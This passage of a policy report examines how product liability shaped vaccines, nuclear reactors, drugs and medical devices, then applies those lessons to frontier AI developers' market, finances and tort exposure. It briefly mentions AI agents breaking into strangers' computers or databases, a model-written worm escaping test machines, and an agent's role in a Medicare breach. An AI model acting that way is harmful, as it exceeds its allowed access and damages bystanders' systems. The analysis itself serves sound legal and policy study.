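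Victims received much more than TEPCO's assets could have provided, and probably more than they would have under the American cap alone. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident involving three American reactors would be capped at a combined $47.8 billion, with any compensation beyond that left to Congress.

But a rescue weakens the incentive that unlimited liability is supposed to create. An expected bailout limits a company's losses much as a cap does, an effect Trout calls "charity hazard". TEPCO's shareholders lost most of their investment, but they might have lost all of it in a bankruptcy. Japan's other nuclear operators now pay yearly into the compensation system, which was set up after the accident.

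## What do lawsuits over drugs and medical devices show?

Congress gave vaccine makers and reactor owners special protection from lawsuits. Most other American drug and medical device companies have to defend themselves in court when a product hurts someone. Their experience shows how ordinary liability affects research, new products and safety.

### Liability and research spending

A company that expects lawsuits has less money for research, but it also has more to gain from inventing a safer product. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, tried to find out which effect is larger. Using data on large American manufacturers in the 1980s, they compared the cost of each firm's liability insurance with its research intensity, the share of its sales spent on research and development.

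Firms with higher liability costs did more research, except at very high costs, where the relationship reversed. Viscusi and Moore estimated that liability raised research intensity by 15% for a firm with average liability costs, so a company that would otherwise have spent 4% of its sales on research would spend 4.6%. Liability costs were more strongly linked to research on products than on manufacturing processes. That fits the way American courts treat design, because a company with a defective design may owe damages for injuries caused by any unit it sold.

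The data cannot show that liability caused the extra research. Companies that launch unfamiliar products may attract more lawsuits and pay higher premiums, which would produce the same pattern even if liability had no effect on research. Viscusi and Moore themselves found that industries with fast technological change and many patents had high liability costs relative to their sales.

Changes in the law provide a better test. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) describe their earlier study, which found that medical device patenting fell after American states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Doctors who face fewer lawsuits may have less reason to buy equipment that prevents injuries, so inventors have less reason to develop it.

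Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, is much less optimistic about liability than these results might suggest. He argues that courts are biased against new kinds of risk, and supports this with an experiment on state judges. The judges had to choose which of two drugs for body scans a company should sell. The old drug killed 1 patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new drug was 1 in 150,000, but the true figure could have been between zero and 1 in 50,000. Although the new drug was probably safer, 57% of the judges chose the old one. They said that people blame a company less for a well-known danger than for a new one. If companies expect courts to think this way, liability could encourage research into familiar products and still keep some safer inventions off the market.

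### How implant makers lost their suppliers

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. The FDA cleared its implant in 1983, and surgeons liked it, but several years later they found that the implants were breaking apart and damaging patients' bones. Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, so patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the plastic for the implants.

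Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company's total revenue from the product was a few thousand dollars. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and spouses. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or about $61,000 per lawsuit. Similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants drew in other large suppliers, including General Electric and Union Carbide.

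Suppliers of materials for medical implants concluded that the sales were not worth the risk of lawsuits. Polymer makers earned only 0.005% as much revenue from the whole implant market as from their other customers. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others required buyers to promise to cover the supplier's legal costs and prove they had the money to do so.

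Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why a supplier would leave instead of raising its price. Suppose implant makers value a unit of plastic at anything between 0 and 1, the plastic costs nothing to produce, and each unit sold brings the supplier an average legal cost of l. If the supplier charges p, a share 1 − p of the implant makers will buy, so its profit is

(p − l)(1 − p)

The most profitable price is (1 + l)/2. Without liability, the supplier charges 0.5 and half the implant makers buy. If l is 0.5, the price rises to 0.75 and only a quarter buy. Once l reaches 1, no implant maker will pay enough to cover the legal cost, and the supplier stops selling to them. Its sales to carmakers and textile firms are unaffected, so it has almost as much reason as before to invent better plastics.

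#### The fall in implant patents

To test the model, Galasso and Luo collected 46,645 American medical device patents filed from 1985 to 1995. They sorted these into 2,696 narrow technology classes and used a text search to find the classes made up mostly of implants. They then compared patenting in implant classes with patenting in other device classes, before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the product failures themselves might have discouraged inventors.

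Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends until 1990, and the gap grew as more suppliers withdrew. Polymer patenting did not fall, even at DuPont. Liability had therefore reduced research by implant makers but not by their suppliers.

Two further checks make it less likely that implant makers cut research because they feared lawsuits against themselves or because patients no longer wanted implants. Foreign implant makers faced the same American courts and patients but could more easily buy plastic abroad, and their patenting in the United States fell less. Hospital records showed no significant drop in implant operations relative to other procedures.

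Patents can be a poor guide to what reaches patients, so Galasso and Luo also counted FDA applications for the highest-risk devices. Applications for implants fell by about half relative to other devices, although this estimate is less precise. Galasso and Luo calculated that patients, hospitals and manufacturers lost between $4.1 billion and $11.9 billion a year because of the missing devices. That range does not fully account for injuries some of those devices might have caused, so it overstates the loss if many of them would have failed as Vitek's did.

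#### A law to bring suppliers back

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which lets suppliers of raw materials and parts leave an implant lawsuit early. It does not protect a supplier that helped design, test or make the implant, or whose material was defective. By 2016, suppliers had invoked the law in five cases and won them all.

Existing legal doctrines already protected suppliers of general-purpose materials, but DuPont had to spend ten years in court proving that they applied. The 1998 law reduced suppliers' legal costs by allowing early dismissal.

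Implant patenting recovered four or five years after the law passed. Implant makers had meanwhile looked for new materials and offered suppliers stronger guarantees, so the law may not explain the whole recovery. Patenting did not rise above its earlier trend to make up for the lost years, which suggests that companies had abandoned some inventions rather than postponed them.

Galasso and Luo expect similar withdrawals where a large supplier serves many industries, its riskiest customers are small firms that could go bankrupt, and the harm is too unpredictable to cover in a contract. They name AI as a likely example, since a model provider could also refuse to serve risky uses.

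### What happens to new devices during a lawsuit

DuPont was an unusual defendant because it had not made the faulty product. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied lawsuits against the device makers themselves. They followed 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020 and recorded when each applied to the FDA to sell a new device in any of 2,089 product categories. They matched these applications to 37 groups of lawsuits, each made up of similar claims that federal courts had assigned to a single judge. The groups contained 215,483 cases against 16 of the companies.

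In a year without active litigation, a company in one of the affected categories had a 37% chance of applying to sell at least one new device in that category. During litigation, the chance fell by about 15 percentage points, or roughly 40%. For rivals that sold the same type of device but were not sued, it fell by about 6 percentage points. Lawsuits typically lasted about seven years, so patients could wait a long time for an improved product.

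The slowdown did not spread to the defendants' other products. A company facing lawsuits over one kind of hip implant, for example, did not launch significantly fewer hip implants of other kinds. Defendants launched somewhat more devices in less closely related parts of the same medical specialty, perhaps because they moved staff and money there. Their patenting did not fall and may have risen.

New applications recovered around the second year after litigation ended, whether the lawsuits had been short or long. If companies had only needed time to develop safer designs, applications should have started to recover during the longer lawsuits. Galasso and Luo suggest that legal advice was part of the reason for the delay. A company that redesigns a product during a lawsuit may give the patients' lawyers evidence that the old design was defective, which gives it an incentive to keep the safer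 version off the market until the case ends. Some of the delay therefore comes from the rules of litigation, and shorter cases could reduce it without reducing what companies pay for injuries.

Something other than the lawsuits, such as bad publicity, might have caused the slowdown. To test this, Galasso and Luo used a gap in the FDA's public records. Between 1999 and 2019, the agency let manufacturers of about 100 types of device send some injury and malfunction reports to a separate, unpublished database. Reports in the public database made lawsuits more likely, but the 5.8 million hidden reports did not. This difference let Galasso and Luo isolate changes in litigation that had little to do with how dangerous a device was. They again found fewer launches when lawsuits increased, but the estimated effect is too large to believe, because it implies that litigation lowers the chance of a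 launch by more than 100 percentage points. The simpler comparison, which found a 40% drop, is a better guide to the size of the effect.

#### Were the new devices safer?

Devices that companies introduced during litigation had fewer adverse-event reports than their earlier devices, and the reports were less serious. The share of reports involving death or injury was 21 percentage points lower for devices introduced during litigation and 47 points lower for those introduced after it.

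These figures do not measure the risk to a patient, because Galasso and Luo did not know how many people used each device. Doctors might also have avoided a product with a bad reputation for their sickest patients. Patents provide separate evidence that companies worked harder on safety. During litigation, the share of a company's patents in the affected technologies that dealt with safety or product failures rose by 1.7 percentage points, from an average of 6.6% across all its medical patents. The increase disappeared when the lawsuits ended, though the inventions could still have improved later products.

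### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

Companies often argue that injured patients should not be able to sue over a product that the FDA has judged safe enough to sell. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court largely agreed for devices that had passed the agency's strictest review. Federal law pre-empts most state-law claims over the parts of those devices that the FDA examined, usually the design. Patients could still sue over devices that had passed a lighter review, which requires only that a device be substantially equivalent to an existing product.

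Galasso and Luo compared strictly reviewed devices with high-risk devices that had passed the lighter review. After the ruling, the chance that a company faced active litigation over a strictly reviewed device fell by 3.1 percentage points a year relative to the other group. Before 2008, litigation had reduced the chance of a new launch among strictly reviewed devices by 12 percentage points, but afterwards it had no detectable effect. This may be because more of the remaining cases were about manufacturing faults, which a company can correct without changing the device's design.

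Together, their estimates imply that launches of the protected devices became about 4 percentage points more likely each year, relative to the unprotected ones. This is some of the best evidence that pre-emption brings new products to market. It does not show whether the devices came from new competitors, because the sample contains only leading companies.

#### Generic drugs

The Supreme Court gave makers of generic drugs even broader protection. A generic is a cheaper copy of a brand-name drug, and federal law requires it to have the same active ingredient and the same warnings. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), patients who had developed a severe movement disorder after taking a generic stomach medicine for years argued that the label should have warned them more clearly. The Court ruled against them five to four because the companies could not have strengthened the label without breaking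 federal law.

*Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013) extended this reasoning to a drug's design. Karen Bartlett suffered severe skin injuries from a generic painkiller, and a jury awarded her $21 million. The Court threw out the award, again by five to four, because the company could not legally change the drug's ingredients. It rejected the argument that the company could have obeyed both state and federal law by not selling the drug.

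Brand-name companies do not have this protection, because the FDA lets them strengthen a warning before it approves the new wording. Two patients with the same injury from the same medicine can therefore have very different rights, depending on whether the pharmacist gave them the brand-name or the generic version. The Court admitted in *Mensing* that this made little sense from the patients' point of view.

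Lower legal costs should make generics cheaper to sell, and competition between identical pills should pass much of the saving to buyers. But there are no good estimates of how the rulings affected entry or prices. Generics already filled about four in five American prescriptions, so the threat of lawsuits had hardly kept them out of the market. In 2012, between the two rulings, Congress also introduced fees that paid for faster FDA reviews of generics, so any later increase in entry could have come from the faster reviews.

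The rulings more clearly weaken the incentive to update warnings, at least in principle. Generic makers must still report side effects to the FDA, but they have little financial reason to look for a danger that the label omits. If the brand-name company stops selling the drug, no remaining seller can both change the warning on its own and be sued for failing to do so. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic companies update their labels, which could have made them liable again, but it withdrew the proposal in 2018.

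Some courts have shifted liability to the brand-name company. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that patients injured by a generic could sue the brand-name company that wrote the label, even though it had not sold them the pills. Most American courts have rejected such claims. Like DuPont, brand-name companies can face large claims in California over a product that earned them nothing, but they at least control the warning.

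#### Prices and prescriptions

For drugs that remain open to lawsuits, the price probably includes some of the cost of liability. Manning, who had attributed most of the price of the DTP vaccine to liability, compared drug prices in the United States and Canada in a 1997 paper and concluded that liability explained much of the difference. But Canada also limits the prices of patented drugs, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from lawsuits. The vaccine comparison is more convincing because it used two similar products in the same country.

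Making the manufacturer pay more can also make other people less careful and increase the use of a risky product. Helland and colleagues, whose 2018 paper Galasso and Luo summarise, studied state reforms that shifted liability from doctors towards drug companies. They found that doctors in those states prescribed more. A company that charges one national price will not change it because of a single state's law, but doctors in that state owe a smaller share of the damages if a drug hurts someone. Extra prescriptions can help patients as well as hurt them, so the finding does not prove that the reforms made people less safe.

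### Does liability add much when regulators and buyers already care about safety?

Shavell, whose models explain how liability can make firms careful, is also a prominent sceptic of product liability. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that its benefits are often smaller than its costs. A company whose drug or car injures people may lose customers and get into trouble with regulators even if nobody sues, so liability should get credit only for the safety it adds beyond these pressures. It should also get credit only for compensation that victims would not have received from their own insurance.

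For every dollar that reaches the victim of a product accident, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Companies recover much of the combined cost of compensation and legal expenses from their customers. The vaccine compensation fund spent far less on lawyers.

Polinsky and Shavell support their argument with studies of three industries during a period when lawsuits were increasing rapidly:

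- Liability costs for makers of small private aircraft rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents had been falling for decades, and it fell more slowly after liability expanded.
- A statistical study of American road deaths from 1950 to 1988 found no clear effect of liability. Case studies of five vehicle safety problems found that reputation and regulators would eventually have brought about every improvement, although lawsuits may have hastened some of them.
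- The surge in lawsuits over the DTP vaccine left the vaccine itself essentially unchanged.

They think liability can still be useful. For example, if a lawnmower throws stones at its user because neither buyers nor regulators have thought of adding a shield, the threat of a lawsuit might persuade the manufacturer to add one. Liability is also more useful for a product that few people buy, such as a space heater from a local manufacturer, because journalists and regulators are less likely to notice its faults. The case for liability is stronger still when the victims are bystanders.

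This is a problem for competition because the space heater's maker is likely to be a small company. Liability may therefore do the most good among the firms least able to spread its legal costs over many sales.

#### The case for keeping it

The legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky responded in the same journal with *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), which argued that the evidence came nowhere near proving the sceptics' claims and that the analysis had left out other benefits of liability. One omission was fairness, which the original article excluded from its calculations. Someone who believes that a careless company should answer to its victims will still believe this even if the company's insurer, or the victim's, could have paid the bill more cheaply.

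Polinsky and Shavell replied that they had described general tendencies, mainly for widely sold products, and had never claimed that liability was pointless for all such products. That narrower claim is easier to defend, but the statistics support it only modestly. Most road deaths are not caused by car defects, so liability could prevent many injuries from defects without visibly changing the total. Better roads, new regulations and safer driving could also hide the effect.

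Other research suggests that liability can increase deaths. A study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, cited by Viscusi, estimated that state laws limiting liability prevented about 24,000 accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000. They reasoned that lawsuits make medicines, medical care and safety equipment more expensive, so people use less of them. However, the states chose when to pass these laws, and other changes in those states could have affected the number of deaths.

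Galasso and Luo found more safety patents and less serious injury reports during litigation over medical devices. This is evidence against the sceptics' view that lawsuits make little difference to safety when regulators and buyers already provide pressure, because the FDA regulates these devices and trained professionals choose them. The study's measures are imperfect, but they relate more directly to these products than national accident rates do.

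Vitek's jaw implant shows that regulation and liability can both fail to prevent harm. The FDA cleared the implant and surgeons recommended it before anyone understood how it would fail. The threat of liability did not prevent the disaster either, because Vitek had too little money to pay its victims and DuPont had too little influence over the implant's design to make it safer.

### Did lawsuits drive sellers out?

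The studies provide much less evidence about the number of competitors than about research. Galasso and Luo found no sign that device makers permanently left the categories in which patients had sued them. But the companies in their sample were among the largest in the industry, so the data would not include a small manufacturer that closed after one expensive lawsuit or never opened because it could not get insurance.

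In the implant case, companies of every size patented less after the suppliers withdrew, but the six largest cut back less than the others. They could more easily offer suppliers financial guarantees or find materials abroad. This suggests that a supplier's liability can give its biggest customers an advantage over smaller firms, even if those customers face no extra lawsuits.

| Outcome | Best evidence | Main weakness |
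|---|---|---|
| Research | More research at moderate liability costs; no fall in defendants' patenting; a 36% fall in implant patenting after suppliers withdrew | Innovative firms may attract more lawsuits |
| Product launches | About 40% less likely each year for defendants in the affected category, with a smaller drop for rivals and a recovery afterwards | Covers only 45 leading device makers |
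| Number of sellers | Large defendants stayed, but many material suppliers left | Nobody counted the small firms that closed or never entered |
| Safety | Less serious injury reports for devices launched during and after litigation; no clear effect on aircraft or road deaths | No data on how many patients used each device; national death rates can hide small effects |

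## How closely does frontier AI resemble vaccines, reactors and drugs?

When Congress shielded vaccine makers in 1986, companies were leaving the market. Frontier AI has almost as few suppliers, but they are growing extremely fast. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) count about three companies at the leading edge: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with xAI as a possible fourth.

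### The market in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate, which extrapolates recent sales to a full year, rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's run rate alone was about $81 billion by the end of October, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

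OpenAI's annualized revenue is $50 billion or about $70 billion, depending on the accounting. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that when a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. The $70 billion figure uses Anthropic's method.

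On that basis, Anthropic has 54% of the two companies' combined sales and OpenAI has 46%. Google sells its models alongside search, advertising and cloud services, so its share is hard to measure. But if OpenAI and Anthropic together hold even 60% of the market, their shares alone put the Herfindahl index just above 1,800, the Justice Department's threshold for a highly concentrated market.

Few companies can afford to compete at this level. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure and took in $16.3 billion (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). That spending covers serving customers as well as training, so it is more than the cost of a new model. In all of 2025, the company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure and earned only about $4.6 billion (Kanchwala, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion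 Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*). It has since committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and about half of it after 2030.

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) identify economies of scale and scope that could concentrate the market further, because a developer can train a model once and then sell it to any number of customers for many tasks. They also worry that one company could come to dominate the market, and that companies owning several stages of the supply chain could disadvantage rivals.

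Yet competition was fierce when they wrote. In user ratings, the top-ranked model had only about a 58% chance of beating the fourth-ranked one, and xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. In the earlier economic model of pure price competition, only one firm can recover its fixed costs when prices are that low.

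Anthropic's accounts for 2026 suggest less severe competition. Computing, sales, marketing and partnerships cost 74 cents per dollar of revenue, even with training included. The company also said it had sometimes wanted more computing power than cloud providers would supply. Quantity competition, in which capacity limits what each firm can sell, therefore still seems the better model.

#### Cheaper models six months behind

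Goldstein and Salib dispute that any of this makes AI a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Meta, DeepSeek, Qwen and others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models match the leading models of about six months earlier, cost far less to train, and are often free. Each improvement at the frontier takes much more computing power than the last, while better algorithms keep making older capabilities cheaper to reproduce.

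Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a large user base gives a developer a lasting lead. Developers now improve models largely by having them work on problems with checkable answers in virtual environments, so user data matters less than it did.

A customer's choice of suppliers depends on what it needs. A shop that wants a chatbot can use a six-month-old model from one of many suppliers. A bank that wants the strongest available defence against hackers may have only three or four choices.

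Suppose liability required every developer to spend $100 million a year on testing and legal costs. That would be about 0.6% of what Anthropic was spending on computing in early 2026, but all of the annualised revenue that Trout reported in mid-2025 for Cohere, a smaller developer. Fixed legal costs are therefore unlikely to change how many companies reach the frontier, but they could reduce the number of smaller companies that follow.

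### Comparing the four industries

| | Childhood vaccines | Nuclear reactors | Drugs and devices | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets hurt | The child vaccinated | Mostly bystanders | Patients | Customers and bystanders |
| Pattern of losses | Rare, mostly separate injuries | One accident can affect a whole region | One defect can injure thousands over years | Often small so far, but one flaw can affect many users at once |
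| What the maker loses besides damages | Sales and reputation | The reactor, which may be worth billions | Sales and reputation | Sales and reputation |
| Approval before release | Licence from the FDA | Licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | FDA review, lighter for many devices | None in most places |
| Tracing the cause | Hard for one child, but the law presumes some causes | Easy for a meltdown, hard for a later cancer | Often disputed | Often hard, with several companies involved |
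| Guaranteed demand | Strong: school rules and government purchases | Fairly strong once a plant is running | Moderate: insurance pays for much of it | Weak: customers mostly pay for what they use |
| Speed of change | Decades | Decades | Years | Months |
| Legal reach over foreign rivals | They need approval to sell | They need approval to build | They need approval to sell | Weak for models that anyone can download |

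*The approval and foreign-rival rows describe American law for the three older industries.*

#### Customers, bystanders and shared flaws

Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about product liability apply best to widely sold products whose buyers can stop buying from an unsafe seller. AI coding assistants that damage their users' files fit that description, at least once users notice the damage. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer is closer to a reactor that contaminates its neighbours, because the victim is not a customer.

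But a meltdown also destroys the owner's plant, whereas the Medicare breach left OpenAI's model and computers intact. A liability cap could therefore weaken an AI developer's safety incentives more than it weakened a reactor owner's. The developer could still lose customers and much of its market value, but only if people learned what had happened and blamed the company.

Losses are also more likely to happen at the same time than they are with vaccines. Suppose a million users each have a 1 in 10,000 chance every year of losing $10,000. If their accidents are unrelated, about 100 of them lose money in a typical year, and the developer owes about $1 million. If instead there is a 1 in 10,000 chance every year that a single flaw hits all of them at once, the developer owes nothing in most years and $10 billion when the flaw strikes. The average is still $1 million a year. But a developer with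 $1 billion in assets can pay for all the separate accidents and only a tenth of the shared one, so its expected payment for the shared flaw is $100,000 a year.

The vaccine fund is a poor guide to losses of this kind. Its small tax on each dose can be set using the many separate claims it pays, which show how often injuries occur. Without such a record, an AI fund might collect too little for years without anyone noticing.

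#### Releasing a product without a licence

The argument that shielding vaccine makers from liability did little harm depends on the FDA's requirements for vaccines. If a company is shielded and no agency has to approve its product, safety depends on the company's customers, reputation and judgment.

Most AI developers do not need a licence to release a model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to get approval before release. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not require a licence either. China comes closer to prior approval because it requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch, though its rules focus heavily on what the chatbots say.

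American regulators can still act after release. Franzen reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded information from Anthropic in October 2026 on product safety and other subjects. Such an investigation can lead to penalties, but it doesn't give the public evidence from trials before the product is sold, as an FDA licence does. The vaccine experience therefore supports a liability shield for AI only if a government first builds an agency able to test the models.

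#### Who caused the November outages?

A series of American outages in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to trace a cause. *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (Kitson, 2026) reports that flights stopped, cash machines failed, and people could not open their Outlook email or iCloud photos. According to *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026), Wall Street and National Security Agency sources told Congress that AI models had found so many security flaws that organisations rushed to install repairs, which overwhelmed their systems. The homeland security secretary blamed new technology running on very old computers and was 98% certain that the outages were not a cyberattack.

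Suppose an AI found real weaknesses in an old computer system, and the repairs caused a failure that stranded passengers. A passenger would struggle to decide whom to sue. Finding the weaknesses was useful. The organisation that installed the repairs may have hurried, but waiting could have let hackers in. Neglect of the old system might have mattered more than either the AI's work or the speed of the repairs. If courts made the AI developer pay whenever its model played some part in a failure, they would discourage it from looking for flaws.

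The vaccine programme can presume that a vaccine caused certain injuries because doctors can list its known side effects. Nobody could write a similar list for an AI system that writes software, gives medical advice and searches other computers for weaknesses. A no-fault fund could compensate injured people without establishing the cause, but lawmakers would still have to decide which companies should pay into it.

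#### Old models in slow courts

OpenAI released seven updates in the 20 months after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, by Korinek and Vipra's count. If a lawsuit over an AI accident took seven years, as lawsuits over medical devices do, the court would be judging a model that its developer had replaced many times.

Liability can still work at that speed, because a developer chooses its precautions in advance, knowing it may have to pay later. Negligence becomes harder to apply, since the court must reconstruct what care was reasonable for an obsolete model. Strict liability avoids that problem. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, argues that a written rule may also be out of date by the time regulators understand a new capability and complete the legal process. A safe harbour based on such a rule could protect developers that meet the outdated standard but ignore newer dangers.

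Because AI changes quickly, it may also avoid the long delays in new products that accompanied lawsuits against device makers. A developer that held back improvements for years would fall behind free open-weight models.

#### Customers who can leave and rivals out of reach

Government recommendations give vaccine makers steady demand, but AI developers have no equivalent. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 came from customers who paid by usage, often without a long-term commitment. But some of its computing contracts require it to pay even for capacity it does not need.

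Developers' sales are growing rapidly, so it is hard to argue that they need a liability shield to stay in business, as vaccine makers did. A fall in sales could change that quickly, because a developer would have the same computing bills and less money to pay the people its models had harmed.

Foreign competitors can also reach American users more easily with AI than with vaccines. A foreign vaccine maker needs approval to sell in the United States, but an American can download the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without buying anything from their makers. A plaintiff who won a lawsuit against a Chinese developer might be unable to collect damages unless the company had assets within the court's reach.

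Liability could therefore give these developers the same advantage that judgment-proof firms have over rivals that can pay damages. The six-month gap limits how much business they could take from the leaders, because customers who need the newest capabilities cannot switch. An American business that builds a product on a Chinese model also remains within reach of American courts, whether or not the model's developer does.

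### Can the leading developers pay?

Trout and Friedman seem to disagree about whether AI developers are judgment-proof. Trout asked whether developers could pay about $20 billion, the most that commercial insurers could plausibly cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but many startups plausibly could not. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money if an accident did not frighten their investors.

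Those judgments rest on finances from mid-2025, when Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company's initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it had $131 billion on hand before the offering, which raised another $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). Together, those sums come to about $212 billion before any later spending, more than ten times Trout's figure.

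Other leading developers also look able to pay $20 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's value at $1.25 trillion, although the company has $750 billion of computing commitments. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in an offering in June. Trout's doubts now apply mainly to smaller developers.

Friedman warns that someone might use AI to spread a virus even more destructive than COVID-19. That pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, 800 times the loss Trout considered. The table uses Anthropic as an example to show how much the size of the loss matters, and includes the $500 billion nuclear accident that the Congressional Budget Office analysed.

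| Damage | Share Anthropic could pay from $212 billion | Share it could pay if investors bought the whole company for $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 100% | 100% |
| $500 billion | 42% | 100% |
| $16 trillion | 1.3% | 9% |

The last column is too optimistic, because investors would pay much less for a company that had just caused a disaster. Even the $212 billion would not all go to victims. About $71 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, and missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other contracts. In a bankruptcy, victims would usually share what was left with the company's other unsecured creditors. Anthropic warned in its filing that a severe AI incident could cause more damage than the insurance industry could cover.

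Trout and Friedman can therefore both be right. A leading developer can pay for a $20 billion accident, but no company could pay for another pandemic, which is why Friedman wants rivals to share the losses that one company can't cover. Trout supports compulsory insurance for a different reason, believing that the race between developers distorts their choices more than limited assets do. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

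The effect of limited assets depends on how likely the largest disasters are. Suppose a developer with $212 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $16 trillion one. The smaller accident adds $20 million a year to expected harm, and the larger one adds $160 million. The developer would expect to pay all of the first amount but only about $2 million of the second. It would bear 12% of the total expected harm, even though it could pay in full for the smaller accident, which is 100 times as likely.

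## What would making developers liable do?

Van der Merwe and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how American tort law could already hold an AI developer liable. Researchers at an AI company ask a new model to write a computer worm, to see whether it can. The worm escapes from the test computers and damages millions of machines around the world. How hard it would be to win a lawsuit against the company depends on which rule the court applies.

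### One accident under three rules

Under negligence, the worm's victims would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their losses. Their lawyers would ask for test plans and staff emails, then hire experts to compare the company's precautions with those of its rivals. Skipping a safeguard that most of the industry uses would count heavily against the company. Obeying every regulation would help its defence but usually wouldn't be enough to win.

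Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. If the company failed to check its test computers for weaknesses, the victims must also show that a check would have stopped the worm. As Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), American courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a judge or jury may conclude that the act caused it.

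Product liability probably wouldn't help these victims, because it covers products that a company has sold or otherwise distributed, and this model was still in testing. Ramakrishnan finds the same gap when thieves steal a model or when a developer uses an agent internally, as OpenAI did before the Medicare breach. For a model already on the market, victims would usually argue that a safer design was feasible or that the warnings were inadequate. They would also have to persuade the court that a model is a product. A federal judge in Florida accepted this for a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), though the ruling came early in the case and doesn't bind other courts.

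If a court classed frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, victims would have to prove only that the activity caused the damage, not that there was carelessness or a defect. The judge would first weigh how large the risks are, how far care can reduce them, how unusual the activity is and how much it benefits society. The worm's victims would have a fairly good argument, because few companies build such models and the danger came from the company's own laboratory. People harmed by a model the company had already released would have a weaker argument, because courts seldom apply this kind of strict liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its possession.

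Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would keep negligence as the main rule but change it in two ways. Under the proposal, courts would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone if, for example, the model did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Courts would also extend the duty of care to some losses that negligence law now ignores. An agent that repeatedly enters a database without damaging it may force the owner to spend heavily on security, and the owner usually can't recover that money. Services Australia was in much the same position after the Medicare breach.

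### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software of all kinds, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. If a country misses the deadline, its residents generally can't rely on the directive against a private company until the country has written it into law.

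A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. Judges can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim has shown that it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can often pursue its importer or representative instead.

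The directive has two large limits for AI. Individuals can claim compensation under it for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but it doesn't cover property or data used only for work, so a hospital could not use it to recover the cost of deleted records. A company can also escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence. Developers often can't predict what a new model will do, so they might rely on this defence more than most manufacturers.

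In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose information about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses and others whose losses fall outside the product directive therefore still depend on each country's law.

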